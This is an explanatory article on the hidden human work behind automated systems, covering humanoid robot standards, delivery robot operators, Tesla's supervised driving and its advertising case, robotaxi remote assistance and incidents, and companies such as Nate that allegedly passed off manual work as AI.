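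Digit 5 has sensors to detect people and can avoid them, stop, or sit down, which greatly reduces how far it could fall. Agility's goal is "cooperative safety", which it defines as working in the same space as people, at a safe distance, without barriers. This is coexistence, the lowest step on the four-step scale for factory robots. Claims Journal notes that legged humanoids remain less predictable and more dangerous near people than similar robots on wheels.

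The first customers should get Digit 5 in the first half of 2027, and Agility plans general sales by the end of that year. MoveTheNeedle.news reports that GXO will start with the older Digit 4 at two more warehouses in early 2027 and switch to Digit 5 later, so new barriers are likely to go up in the meantime. Agility also cites more than $300 million in orders for Digit 5, which, according to GeekWire, come from a single contract for 1,000 robots and depend on Agility meeting certain milestones.

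There is no finished international safety standard for industrial robots that must balance actively. When ISO members proposed one, ISO had nothing published or in development for these robots. Its standard for driverless trucks excluded them, and its standards for robot arms did not cover the risks of moving around. The new standard, ISO 25785-1, was still a committee draft in mid-2026. Novanta, a company that takes part in the drafting, says work began in July 2025 on a three-year timetable. That would put publication around mid-2028, after a wider round of comments and votes.

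The draft ISO standard covers robots that could become unstable without power, in workplaces closed to the public. It excludes homes, so it would not apply to NEO. It also excludes robots whose speed and direction of travel are controlled solely by an operator. A factory would therefore need to know whether a humanoid is controlled this way before it could tell whether the standard applies. A second part, on installing these robots for particular jobs, is planned.

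China may get binding rules first. In August 2026 its industry ministry proposed writing at least 100 humanoid standards by 2028, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026). The draft defines humanoids as machines that can perform complex tasks autonomously, Xinhua reported. On 2 December the ministry announced a consultation on plans for several mandatory standards, including one on mechanical safety (周 and 张, *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求*, 2026). These are plans to write standards, and nobody has to comply with them yet.

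### How many delivery robots can one person look after?

Delivery robots are low and have wheels, so falling is a minor problem, and they depend on people in offices instead. Serve Robotics, which runs a large fleet in the United States, estimated that its robots could handle more than 80% of their environment on their own. Sherwood News reported that when a robot meets a blocked path or a construction zone, it signals a human supervisor, who can advise it or step in. The advice is remote assistance, since the robot still controls its own movement. At that time, Serve's rival Coco had people steer its robots with Xbox controllers, which is teleoperation.

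The number of robots per operator largely determines whether the business saves any labour, but companies don't disclose it. BTW Media found that Serve discloses neither this ratio nor how often its robots need help. Serve does say it wants remote operators to drive less than 5% of its robots' miles, according to Sacra's *One Operator Manages Many Robots*. If 5% of miles means 5% of the time, one operator could in theory cover 20 robots. But if each of the 20 needs help 5% of the time, independently of the others, two or more will need it at once about 26% of the time. With ten robots per operator, this drops to about 9%. A company must therefore either employ more operators than the average suggests or leave robots waiting on the pavement.

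Starship, another delivery company, claims that its robots run autonomously more than 99% of the time. The other 1% of a half-hour trip would be 18 seconds, enough for a person to guide the robot across one awkward road on every delivery. A three-minute rescue on one trip in ten would give the same average. *The Salary Hiding Inside the Robot* (Jaimin, 2026) reports that Starship's 3,000 robots make more than 125,000 road crossings a day with nobody actively watching, but that neither Starship nor Serve discloses how often a remote worker has to help.

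Coco is the company most likely to have reduced its robots' reliance on human help. *Coco’s new delivery robot is hitting the streets* (Jones, 2026) reports that in February 2026 the company launched a robot that it says operates fully autonomously, whereas its earlier robots relied on remote drivers. That would be a large change from steering by game controller. But this is the company's description of a new product, and measuring a reduction would require the rate of help per delivery before and after the change, preferably on the same streets. CRETech's *Serve Robotics’ new autonomous sidewalk delivery robots don’t require human assist* reports that Serve has also said a new generation of its robots could complete some deliveries without a human in the loop, but only within certain mapped areas.

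Coco's executives have played down the idea of a fleet without people, saying "Every autonomous vehicle company today has somebody watching" in an interview cited in Sacra's *Robots per Operator Drive Delivery Profitability*. Coco designed its system so that an operator can take control in under 300 milliseconds. At 13 miles an hour, its top speed on streets and bike lanes, the new robot would travel about 1.7 m in that time.

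## What must the driver of a car marketed as self-driving still do?

When a delivery robot gets stuck, someone in an office can help it. In a Level 2 car, that help comes from the person in the driver's seat, who must watch the road throughout the drive and is usually also the customer. The best-known Level 2 product is Tesla's "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", or FSD. Its users steer, brake and accelerate less than other drivers but must watch the road just as closely.

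### Watching the car as well as the road

Cameras on all sides of the car send images to an onboard computer, where neural networks build a model of the surroundings and decide how to steer, accelerate and brake. According to Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, a chapter of the Model 3 owner's manual, drivers can use the feature on any type of road and switch it on at any speed below 85 mph. The manual leaves the driver with jobs such as these:

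| Situation | What the software does | What the driver does |
|---|---|---|
| Junction or traffic light | Stops or carries on | Decides which is right and overrides the car if necessary |
| Lane change | Starts it without asking | Checks the lane, and cancels with the steering wheel because the indicator may not work |
| Car backing out of a driveway | Slows or stops, then goes round if there is room | Watches in case the software misjudges the gap |
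| Roadworks, or a narrow road with oncoming cars | Keeps driving | Gets ready to take over |
| Fault that the software has noticed, such as a blocked camera | Sounds a chime and shows a message | Takes the wheel immediately |

The last job is the simplest because the car alerts the driver, but the software can only warn of problems it has detected. Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised) Limitations* says that the cameras may miss objects because of their position or distance. If the software misses a red light, no chime will sound, and only a driver who is watching the road can catch the mistake.

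Tesla also tells drivers never to predict whether the car will stop at a junction, because its behaviour may seem inconsistent. A driver who has seen the car stop correctly at the same light a hundred times is supposed to watch just as closely the next time.

The driver also has little time to intervene. Suppose the car approaches a red light at 40 mph, or about 18 m/s. The stopping distance is the speed squared divided by twice the deceleration, so a comfortable stop at 3 m/s² has to begin about 53 m before the line, and an emergency stop at 7 m/s² about 23 m before it. A driver who expects a comfortable stop has no sign that the software has missed the light until the car passes the 53 m mark without slowing. The car reaches the 23 m mark about 1.7 seconds later, and by then the driver must have noticed that it isn't braking and pressed the pedal. The driver could avoid the problem by braking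 early at every red light, but would then be doing much of the work that FSD is meant to do.

In 2025 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, began investigating Teslas that had run red lights or driven against traffic with FSD on. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Elon Musk says Tesla self-driving makes seniors safer*, reports that the agency had initially identified six crashes at red lights, four of which caused injuries. Six crashes are not a measure of how often FSD misses a light. NHTSA is also asking whether the drivers had any warning or enough time to respond, which matters because a driver who is required to intervene needs time to do so.

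Tesla has promoted FSD to people who may find supervising it especially hard. In July 2026 it posted a video of a 93-year-old woman using the software to visit her family and run errands. Brian White, a personal injury lawyer, told Osmonbekov that people who rely on FSD because of slow reactions or poor eyesight are poorly suited to back it up. White has a professional interest in such cases, but the red-light calculation supports his point. FSD might still suit an older driver who sees and reacts well but finds long journeys tiring.

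### How the car checks attention

An older version of Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* manual told drivers to keep their hands on the wheel. A car can check this by sensing a slight turning force on the wheel, but that doesn't show whether the driver is watching the road. By 2024 Tesla was relying mainly on a cabin camera to monitor drivers, according to a release note reproduced in Not Tesla App's *FSD (Supervised) v12.4.2*. The current manual no longer tells drivers to keep their hands on the wheel at all times. If the camera cannot see the driver's hands and arms clearly, the car prompts the driver to turn the wheel slightly.

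A driver who repeatedly looks away gets a warning on the touchscreen. If the driver ignores a series of increasingly urgent warnings, FSD switches off for the rest of the trip, and if the driver still doesn't steer, the car turns on its hazard lights and pulls over. Tesla calls the loss of FSD for the rest of a trip a "strikeout". Tesla suspends FSD for a week after five strikeouts, but it removes one after three and a half days without a new one, so a driver who got a strikeout every four days would never be suspended.

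The camera can detect where a driver is looking but not whether the driver has understood what is there. It doesn't need a full view of the eyes and works when the driver wears sunglasses. Even so, Fadilpasic (2026), in *'Full Self-Driving' Tesla Owners Can't Stop Falling Asleep At The Wheel*, counts dozens of cases in the United States and Canada in which drivers fell asleep with the system on. The count doesn't show how often this happens, but in each case the checks failed to keep the car's only supervisor awake.

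General Motors' Super Cruise is also Level 2. Drivers may take their hands off the wheel but must keep watching the road. According to Just Auto, Super Cruise has a camera facing the driver and a large coloured band on the steering wheel that shows whether the system is in control. Tesla puts its written warnings on a touchscreen in the middle of the car, where a driver watching the road is less likely to see them, although it adds sounds to the more serious ones. The larger difference is that Super Cruise works only on roads that General Motors has mapped in advance, mainly highways, so its users seldom have to judge whether the car will stop at a traffic light. Its name also suggests only a better cruise control.

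### What Tesla told regulators and buyers

In December 2020 Eric Williams, a lawyer at Tesla, wrote to the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses carmakers and autonomous vehicles. Carscoops quotes Williams as saying that neither FSD nor Autopilot, Tesla's more basic driver-assistance package, was an autonomous system. Tesla was then testing "City Streets", the part of FSD that handles junctions and ordinary roads. According to The Deep Dive, Williams wrote that the final release would "continue to be an SAE Level 2" feature because Tesla expected no change that would hand the whole driving task to the software.

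A month later Elon Musk told investors he was "highly confident" that the car would drive itself more reliably than a human that year, as Insurance Journal (2021) reported. He also posted about reaching Level 5, or full automation. DMV officials asked Tesla about this in a call on 9 March 2021. According to their memo, which the California DMV (2021) released after a public records request, Autopilot engineer CJ Moore answered that "Elon's tweet does not match engineering reality". Tesla's staff described the software as "firmly" Level 2 and could not say whether it would reach Level 5 by year's end.

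The memo also shows how far away the higher levels were. Tesla's representatives said that to reach them, the system would have to need driver intervention only about once every one or two million miles. The pilot then had 824 cars, 753 of them driven by employees, and they had covered about 153,000 miles in total. Even with no interventions, that was too little driving to show that the system met this standard. As a rule of thumb, it takes about three million miles without an intervention to be 95% confident that the true rate is below one per million miles, roughly 20 times the pilot's total.

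Tesla told the officials that Musk was extrapolating from the software's rate of improvement. He could have been sincere even if his forecast did not match the current product. But Williams's letter was also a forecast, and it put the finished feature at Level 2. The two forecasts are consistent only if Musk meant a later product, which buyers of FSD could not easily have known. Tesla also had a reason to describe the feature modestly to the DMV, because it would have needed the department's permission to put a feature at Level 3 or above on public roads.

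On 21 April 2021 the DMV wrote to Williams, encouraging Tesla to describe the feature clearly to customers and the public and warning that misunderstanding the technology's limits "can have tragic consequences". The DMV says that from May, Tesla's website nevertheless advertised a system designed for short and long trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat". Claims Journal's *Tesla Drivers Can Pursue Class Action Over Self-Driving Claims, Judge Rules* (2025) describes a separate website claim about the cars' ability to drive themselves, which ran from October 2016 to August 2024.

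### The California case

The DMV began investigating Tesla's advertising in May 2021 and first accused the company of misleading consumers in July 2022, according to TimesLIVE (2024). The department's own summaries date the accusations to November 2023, probably because they refer to a filing that Transport Topics' *California Set to Suspend Tesla Sales Over Autopilot* describes as an amended complaint. The DMV objected to the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" and to the sentence saying that no action was required. It argued that cars with these features could not operate as autonomous vehicles when the advertisements appeared and still could not.

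Tesla replied in December 2023 that the DMV had known about the names since 2014 and 2016 and had implicitly approved them by doing nothing. The Los Angeles Times' *Tesla's response to the DMV's false-advertising allegations* (2023) quotes Tesla's complaint that the department had never told it the advertising "was or might be problematic". The DMV was slow, but its April 2021 letter had plainly pointed out the risk of misunderstanding, though it did not object to the names. Tesla also argued that California's rules restricted speech that was "truthful and nonmisleading", so its free-speech defence depended on whether the advertising was misleading, which was already in dispute.

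Tesla later changed "Full Self-Driving Capability" to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". A state administrative law judge held a five-day hearing in July 2025 and issued a proposed decision on 20 November. The judge found that a reasonable consumer would probably believe that a car with "Full Self-Driving Capability" could travel safely without a driver's "constant, undivided attention" (quoted in the Daily Dot). The judge also said Tesla's choice of names followed a "long but unlawful tradition" of using ambiguity to mislead consumers (Electrek, 2026).

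The judge proposed suspending Tesla's licences to make and to sell cars in California for 30 days each. According to the California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025), the department adopted the judge's findings on 16 December 2025 but softened the penalties. It permanently stayed the manufacturing suspension, so Tesla could keep making cars, and gave the company 60 days to deal with the name "Autopilot" or have its dealer licence suspended.

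Tesla stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing and kept both licences, according to the California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (17 February 2026). The state had established that the advertising was unlawful, but Tesla never had to stop sales there. Resolving the dispute over the name did not change what the driver had to do.

Four days earlier, Tesla had sued to overturn the ruling. Gizmodo's *Tesla Goes After California DMV, Suing Over False Advertising Decision* quotes Tesla's complaint that the DMV "wrongfully and baselessly" labelled it a false advertiser. According to heise online's *Tesla sues California agency over FSD false advertising ruling*, Tesla argues that the department offered no evidence that any California consumer was confused, and that nobody can buy or use the features without seeing repeated warnings. KTVU's *Tesla faces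 possible sales ban in California over 'misleading' Autopilot marketing* quotes an earlier public reply in which Tesla wrote that "not one single customer came forward".

Tesla does warn people, and some owners in San Jose told KTVU they had never thought their cars could fully drive themselves. The finding about a reasonable consumer doesn't show how many buyers Tesla misled. But the absence of customers from the DMV's case is weak evidence that Tesla misled none, because several had already sued it in other courts over the same product. The warnings don't correct the 2021 sentence either, because a buyer who read both would have had to decide which to believe, or notice that "designed to be able" described an aim.

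In one of those customer lawsuits, a federal judge had allowed two groups of California buyers to sue as a class, but the appeals court reversed this on 16 October 2026. According to Law360's *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes*, the court found no proof that all the buyers had seen the same statement about the cars' hardware. The ruling makes it harder for them to sue together, but it does not mean the statement was true.

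### What drivers may do as of December 2026

Tesla has not released any software that lets owners stop watching the road in their own cars. TechSpot's *Some Tesla owners are using Full Self-Driving for 95% of their trips* (2026) noted in August that FSD was still Level 2, even for people who used it almost all the time. Tesla's sales page, *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, says the car can "drive itself almost anywhere" under active supervision, but also that the software does not make the car autonomous or replace the driver. The Tesla manual tells owners that they "are driving" at all times. Buyers now get a description much closer to the one Tesla gave the DMV in 2020. The main exception is the product's name, which still suggests autonomy.

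Tesla has changed the name in Europe as well. Germany's transport ministry called "Full Self-Driving" misleading because the driver must pay attention and remains fully responsible. Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback* that Tesla offered to call the product "Tesla Assisted Driving" there, in a deal that also won Germany's support for EU-wide approval. Apart from the name, Tesla's German page is largely a translation of the American one.

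The driver must also watch the car's speed. Under the deal with Germany, the country will accept up to 10% above the limit, whereas the version approved in the Netherlands reportedly allows up to 50%, or 75 km/h in a 50 km/h zone. Tesla's American sales page makes the owner responsible for the car's speed and control whether FSD is on or off. Courts can still hold Tesla partly liable, as a Miami jury did in 2025 over a fatal crash involving Autopilot.

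Tesla now expects to allow unsupervised driving in customers' cars in the second quarter of 2027. Owners would first have to add their cars to Tesla's taxi fleet, which operates in limited parts of six American metropolitan areas, according to *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones* (Lambert, 2026). An owner outside those areas would still have to supervise. Tesla had not given insurance details when *Tesla will let you add your Model Y to its Robotaxi fleet* (Mehrotra, 2026) covered the plan in October, so owners do not yet know who would pay after a crash.

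Tesla has also said that customers may receive its Cybercab, a car without a steering wheel, by the end of 2026. Dow (2026), in *Tesla wants to sell you a useless car with no steering wheel*, points out that they would not be able to use it. The software Tesla has released to private owners still requires a driver who can take over, which they couldn't do without a wheel.

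## What do remote staff do for robotaxis?

A robotaxi carries passengers with nobody in the driver's seat, so when its software has low confidence about a situation, help has to come from outside the car. Waymo, a sister company of Google, calls its cars fully autonomous and also employs office staff who advise the cars. In February 2026 Edward Markey, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, sent seven companies 14 questions about such staff. He published their replies in one file, which begins with Interiano's *Aurora’s Responses to Request for Information* (2026), the letter from the driverless-truck company Aurora.

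### From the car's question to its decision

Suppose a Waymo car reaches some roadworks and the software cannot tell which lane is open. Waymo's letter to Markey describes the steps that follow:

1. The software sends a request for advice. It stays in control of the car and keeps trying to answer the question itself.
2. The request goes to a free member of staff who has passed Waymo's test for that type of question.
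3. That person looks at the scene and either answers the question or suggests a path. On average the answer arrives within seconds.
4. The software compares the suggestion with what the car's sensors now detect, then follows it, delays it or rejects it.
5. The staff member returns to a pool and waits for the next request, which may come from any car in the fleet.

Waymo says its software resolves the vast majority of its requests to remote staff before anyone replies. The software also sends some requests when it could confidently continue without help. In a video that Waymo published in 2024, a car is given a suggested path but waits for a cyclist to cross it before moving. Other requests have little to do with driving, such as checks on whether a passenger has left the car dirty.

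All of this counts as remote assistance. Waymo's staff see only the situations that the software has flagged, whereas the driver of a Level 2 car must keep watching for anything that goes wrong. The staff therefore cannot be expected to catch a mistake that the software hasn't noticed.

At Motional, another robotaxi company, the car proposes the plan. If it meets unusual traffic controls at a pick-up area, it stops and sends staff a description of the scene and its planned move. A staff member can approve the plan or suggest another, such as two lane changes in a row to get round a queue. The car makes the move only if its software judges it safe at that moment. If this doesn't resolve the problem, the car stays where it is and Motional may send someone in person.

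### When staff drive the car themselves

Tesla lets its remote staff do more than the other six companies do. They can change a car's destination, reboot its systems or nudge it forward or back. As a last resort, they may also drive it remotely (teleoperation). According to Tesla's letter, an operator can take control only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and can then drive it at up to 10 mph. Tesla says this lets it move a badly placed car without waiting for the emergency services or its own field staff.

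Waymo has one tool that comes close to remote driving. If a car has stopped in a traffic lane on a fast road, a specially trained employee in the United States can prompt it to move onto the shoulder at 2 mph, with the steering at fixed angles. As of February 2026, Waymo had never used the tool outside training.

A car at 10 mph has 25 times the kinetic energy of the same car at 2 mph, and it travels further before a remote operator can react. If the video takes 0.3 seconds to arrive, the operator sees the car about 1.3 m behind its true position at 10 mph, compared with 0.27 m at 2 mph. The car keeps moving while the operator reacts and the return signal reaches it.

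### What the seven companies disclosed

*Remote Back Seat Operators*, from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, summarizes the replies and the answers to later questions from his staff. Its main finding is that no company would say how often its remote staff intervene.

| Company | What remote staff may do | One-way delay | Answer on how often they help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Advise | Not given | It "varies" |
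| May Mobility | Suggest or approve a manoeuvre | 100–140 ms, 500 ms at worst | Confidential, and could mislead |
| Motional | Suggest or approve a path | 300 ms from the car, 80 ms back | Types of request, but no rate |
| Nuro | Give limited, structured advice | 200 ms | No figure, on security and commercial grounds |
| Tesla | Advise, reroute, drive at up to 10 mph | Not given | Left out the question |
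| Waymo | Advise, plus the unused 2 mph tool | 150 ms in the US, 250 ms from abroad | Falling per mile, but the rate is a trade secret |
| Zoox | Assess the scene, suggest a path | 333 ms at worst | No figure |

Markey's office treats the range of delays as a safety problem and cites research suggesting that a 300 ms delay can make remote driving dangerous. The finding matters for Tesla, which gave no figure. It matters much less for advice to a stopped car, because a person needs far longer than a tenth of a second to look at a scene and decide. Markey's office acknowledges that nobody has established what delay would make remote assistance dangerous.

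About half of Waymo's remote staff work in the Philippines, while the other six companies keep theirs in the United States. Markey's office objects that the Philippine staff do not need an American driving licence and that foreign law may govern the data they handle. Waymo replies that they hold Philippine licences, learn the road rules of the places they serve and leave the most complex cases to a team in the United States. The extra 100 ms of delay seems a weaker objection than the one about licences, since the right guidance for a car can depend on local road rules.

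The companies have a reasonable argument for not publishing a simple count of requests. May Mobility points out that firms have no common way of counting them, and Waymo's count would include requests that its software then resolved on its own. But Markey also asked what proportion of sessions changed the car's driving plan, and answering that would have avoided much of this problem. Waymo's reasons for refusing are also hard to reconcile. It says the raw number of requests is "not material" to understanding how its system performs, yet it withholds the data partly because competitors would gain "deep insights" into its engineering progress.

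Motional disclosed that about 90% of its remote sessions in 2022 concerned unusual stationary obstacles, compared with only about 6% by 2026. This suggests that the software got better at getting around obstacles, but it doesn't show that the cars need less help overall. The share would have fallen to 6% if every 100 sessions had shrunk to about 11, with the ten on other subjects unchanged, but also if there were still 100 sessions and 94 were now about something else.

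### What Waymo's staffing figures can show

On the day it answered Markey, Waymo published *Advice, not control* (2026), which reports about 70 remote staff on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars. Each week the cars drove more than four million miles and gave more than 400,000 rides.

With 70 people on duty at a time, there are about 43 cars for each person. Staffing at that level around the clock provides 11,760 hours of work a week, enough for at most 1.8 minutes per ride on average.

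These figures show that remote staff cannot be driving the cars most of the time. If the cars average 20 mph, four million miles take 200,000 hours. Even if all 70 staff did nothing but drive, one car each, they could cover less than 6% of those hours.

However, the figures leave room for frequent advice. If a session lasted 30 seconds and the staff were never idle, they could handle about 1.4 million sessions a week, or one every 2.8 miles. The cars drive about ten miles per ride, including the empty stretches between passengers, so that would be three or four sessions per ride. The result depends heavily on how long sessions last and how busy the staff are, neither of which Waymo has stated precisely:

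| Average session | Miles per session if staff are always busy | Miles per session if staff are busy a tenth of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 0.9 | 9.4 |
| 30 seconds | 2.8 | 28 |
| 2 minutes | 11 | 113 |

The staff cannot be busy all the time, because requests arrive unevenly and some of the 70 deal with collisions or talk to the police. But the same staffing would suit a fleet that needed advice every few miles or one that needed it every hundred miles, so nobody can tell from the ratio of 43 cars per person how often Waymo's cars need help.

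### When the advice is wrong

All seven companies told Markey that their software would disregard dangerous advice. Zoox wrote that its robotaxi "would not act upon" guidance that conflicted with reality or presented a safety risk. An incident in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026 suggests that this assurance is too broad.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, describes one case in its preliminary report *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). A school bus had stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out. Texas law requires drivers in both directions to stop. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to do so. The car then asked remote staff, "is this a school bus with active signals?" A staff member in Novi, Michigan,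 answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the arms were still out. Five other vehicles, all ordinary passenger cars, also passed the bus illegally, but there was no crash.

The software's first response was correct, and the person's answer reversed it. The software's ability to reject advice did not help, probably because the advice was an answer to a factual question. A car can reject a path that would hit a cyclist because its sensors detect the cyclist, but it is much less able to check an answer it requested because its own assessment was uncertain. Waymo's more careful wording, that its software is designed to refuse unsafe "path suggestions", does not clearly cover such an answer.

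Neither a slow connection nor the lack of an American licence seems likely to have contributed, though Markey's office suggests that either might have. The car was stationary when it sent the question. The staff member was in Michigan, so the case is not evidence against the centres in the Philippines. The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause.

Bad advice from remote staff explains only some of Waymo's trouble with school buses. According to The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026), Waymo said in December 2025 that a software issue had contributed to cars slowing or stopping for a bus and then driving on. It recalled 3,067 vehicles that month to update the software. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that the road-safety regulator NHTSA is now examining whether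 the update worked, because most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had installed the update.

*La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports that schools have recorded 19 violations by Waymo vehicles in Austin and six in Atlanta. Waymo says it has had no school bus citation since March 2026. These totals do not separate software faults from human ones, so they cannot show how often remote staff give a wrong answer.

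### Tesla's "unsupervised" miles

In its letter to Markey, Tesla said it had operated a "fully autonomous rideshare service" in Austin since June 2025. For about the first seven months, however, an employee called a safety monitor rode in the cars. Tesla began removing the monitors on 22 January 2026, according to Motorhead (2026), in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, a newsletter critical of Tesla that analyses federal crash reports. The removal seems to have been gradual, since Bonk (2026), in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*, reported only in August that the Austin fleet appeared to be operating without supervision.

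In July, Tesla's head of AI said the company's robotaxi fleet had driven more than 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). Motorhead puts the driverless total at nearly two million miles by the end of September, about as far as Waymo's fleet drove in half a week in February. Tesla has been catching up, and Lambert (2026) found in *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* that it passed Waymo's mileage in Austin for one week in October, though Waymo still drove seven times as far nationally.

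Driverless Tesla robotaxis had already crashed several times by the time of the "zero notable incidents" claim. Motorhead counts 24 such crashes up to September, at a rate of three a month from May to July. Other drivers may have caused many of them. In May 2026 Tesla released its previously confidential descriptions of 17 earlier crashes. Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 'Robotaxi' crashes* shows that in several, another vehicle hit a stationary Tesla.

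Remote operators were driving in five of Tesla's 43 robotaxi crashes since July 2025, by Motorhead's count. The descriptions of three of them show how the help went wrong:

| Date and place | Why the operator took over | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025, Austin | The car would not move forward, and the safety monitor asked for support | The operator drove up a kerb and into a metal fence at 8 mph, causing a minor injury |
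| January 2026, Austin | The safety monitor asked for help with navigation | The operator drove into a construction barricade at 9 mph |
| May 2026, Houston | The car had stopped on a dead-end road | The operator drove onto a grassy slope and hit a hidden tree stump at 2 mph |

Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* reports that Tesla employees were driving two of its cars remotely when they crashed in Austin. Each car had another employee on board but no passengers. Tesla called the service fully autonomous. Both crashes happened close to the 10 mph limit, which may have kept the damage down.

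Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) observes that every remote intervention in the crash reports ended in a collision. This is inevitable because companies file these reports only after crashes. Tesla does not disclose how often its operators drive without crashing, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rate. Tesla's letter of 26 March also did not address Markey's request for details of any crash in which remote staff played a part, although the two Austin crashes had already happened.

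Waymo and Zoox have filed more than 2,700 crash reports since 2021, and Motorhead found none in which a remote operator was driving. The companies write these reports themselves, but a consistent record over five years is better evidence that Waymo's staff advise and do not drive than a letter to a senator is.

Remote driving could become more important to Tesla. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) says that Tesla began commercial service in Austin on 3 September 2026 with the Cybercab, which has no permanently attached steering wheel or pedals. If a Cybercab gets stuck, a police officer or passer-by cannot simply get in and move it. In October, NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) estimated that there were about 1,000 Tesla robotaxis, including both Cybercabs and Model Ys.

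### Is a car that takes advice still Level 4?

SAE International's definition of Level 4 allows remote assistance as long as the system never relies on a person to take over when it fails. One practical test is therefore what the vehicle does when nobody answers a request for help. Aurora says an unanswered request should not affect safety, because the truck would make a safe manoeuvre by itself, such as pulling off the motorway. Waymo and Zoox say their cars can also pull over without help. If so, remote staff keep the service running, but the vehicles can stop safely without them.

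Markey's office draws a different conclusion from the same design, arguing that a car that stops when it loses its connection depends on that connection. The car does need the connection to complete its journey, but this counts against Level 4 only if the car cannot stop safely. Some stops are clearly not very safe. For example, Waymo built its 2 mph tool for a car stranded in a lane of fast traffic, where the passengers would be at risk until the car was moved.

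Tesla's use of remote drivers does not disqualify its service from Level 4 either, as Motorhead accepts. In four of the five crashes, the car had stopped or could not proceed before the operator took control. If the car had stopped safely, its software had done what Level 4 requires. But a person then drove the car, and Tesla still reported all five crashes to NHTSA with its automated system listed as "verified engaged".

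Waymo reports that over its first 127 million fully autonomous miles, its cars had 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers had in the same areas. This record reflects the work of both the cars and the remote staff, so it doesn't show how well the software would do without their advice.

The school bus case is harder to fit into the levels. A Level 4 system is supposed to watch the road, which includes recognising a bus's stop signals, but in Austin a person made that judgement and the car acted on it. The car can still count as Level 4 because the software kept control and could have kept the car where it was. However, a car that sent such a question at every junction could also qualify, provided it could stop safely when nobody replied. To distinguish between the two, a regulator would need to know how often advice changes what a car does, per mile and by type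 of question. Waymo already tracks its requests by city and time of day to plan staffing.

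## When has a product sold as AI relied on hidden workers?

Robotaxi companies acknowledge their remote staff, though they won't say how often those staff help. Some companies selling AI software didn't disclose the people doing its work. Others have faced the same accusation on much weaker evidence.

Workers behind an AI product can do four jobs, only some of which contradict the advertising. For example, a hypothetical app might read photographs of receipts and fill in expense forms. Asking what would happen if all its workers stopped working helps tell the jobs apart.

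| What the workers do | If they all went home | Claims that their work would contradict |
|---|---|---|
| Type in every receipt | The app would produce no forms | That AI reads the receipts |
| Type in the receipts that the software cannot read | Only clear receipts would produce forms | That the app needs no people, or an automation rate that leaves these receipts out |
| Check finished forms | Forms would go out with more mistakes | That nobody is involved, or that the software alone is as accurate as advertised |
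| Label old receipts to train the software | Forms would go out as before, but the software would improve more slowly | Very few, except a promise that nobody sees the receipts |

One person may do several of these jobs in a day. A correction to a form can also become training data for later versions of the software.

### Why companies start with people

The anthropologist Mary Gray and the computer scientist Siddharth Suri use "ghost work" for paid tasks that people do through online platforms, unseen by the customers who think software did them. They studied these workers in the United States and India for their book *Ghost Work* (2019). The writer Astra Taylor coined "fauxtomation" in the 2018 essay *The Automation Charade* for supposed automation that leaves people working beside or behind the machines, sometimes without pay. Taylor worried that fauxtomation gets people used to the idea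 that nobody will need their work.

A company can have good reasons to start with human workers. It can find out whether anyone wants the service before paying to automate it, and software can learn from every order a worker completes. Managers then expect the workers' share of the work to shrink. Gray and Suri doubted that it would shrink to nothing, because each advance in automation tends to create new tasks that software cannot yet do.

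### Orders placed by hand at Nate

Albert Saniger founded Nate in 2018 to sell an app that would complete a purchase on any shopping site with a single tap. The company told investors that the app worked "without human intervention". In April 2025 American prosecutors charged Saniger with fraud (U.S. Department of Justice, *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*). The Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices what companies tell investors, sued at the same time. Saniger pleaded not guilty (MLex, *Former Nate CEO pleads not guilty to US fraud charges*, 2025), so the government's account of Nate is still an allegation.

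The SEC's *Complaint* (2025) says that an investor asked Saniger in February 2020 how often a person had to get involved. Saniger replied that the "automation piece" succeeded 93% to 97% of the time, assuming that Nate's users represented the entire world, and more than 99% of the time on the sites that mattered most. The SEC alleges that workers, mainly in the Philippines, were placing virtually every order by hand at the time. In June 2021 an employee told Saniger that the automation rate was "essentially zero".

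The investor had asked about human involvement. Saniger's wording might describe only the orders that software attempted, and a success rate for a handful of automated orders would be almost no help in answering the investor's question.

Investors also tried the app themselves. The SEC alleges that Saniger had engineers stand by during demonstrations to complete the test purchases, and gave them a list of investors' email addresses so that workers could place those orders promptly. Tests from addresses Nate didn't recognise might have given investors a better idea of how the app handled ordinary orders. Saniger had told one investor that orders took ten seconds on average, but The Information reported in 2022 that workers sometimes placed customers' orders hours late.

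Nate charged shoppers $1 per order to save them a minute or two of typing. If a worker took two minutes per order, 30 orders an hour would bring in $30, which might well have covered the worker's wages. But Nate would have needed another worker for every additional 30 orders an hour, while investors thought they were buying software that could handle more orders without more workers. Shoppers had a different reason to care, because workers were typing in their contact and payment details.

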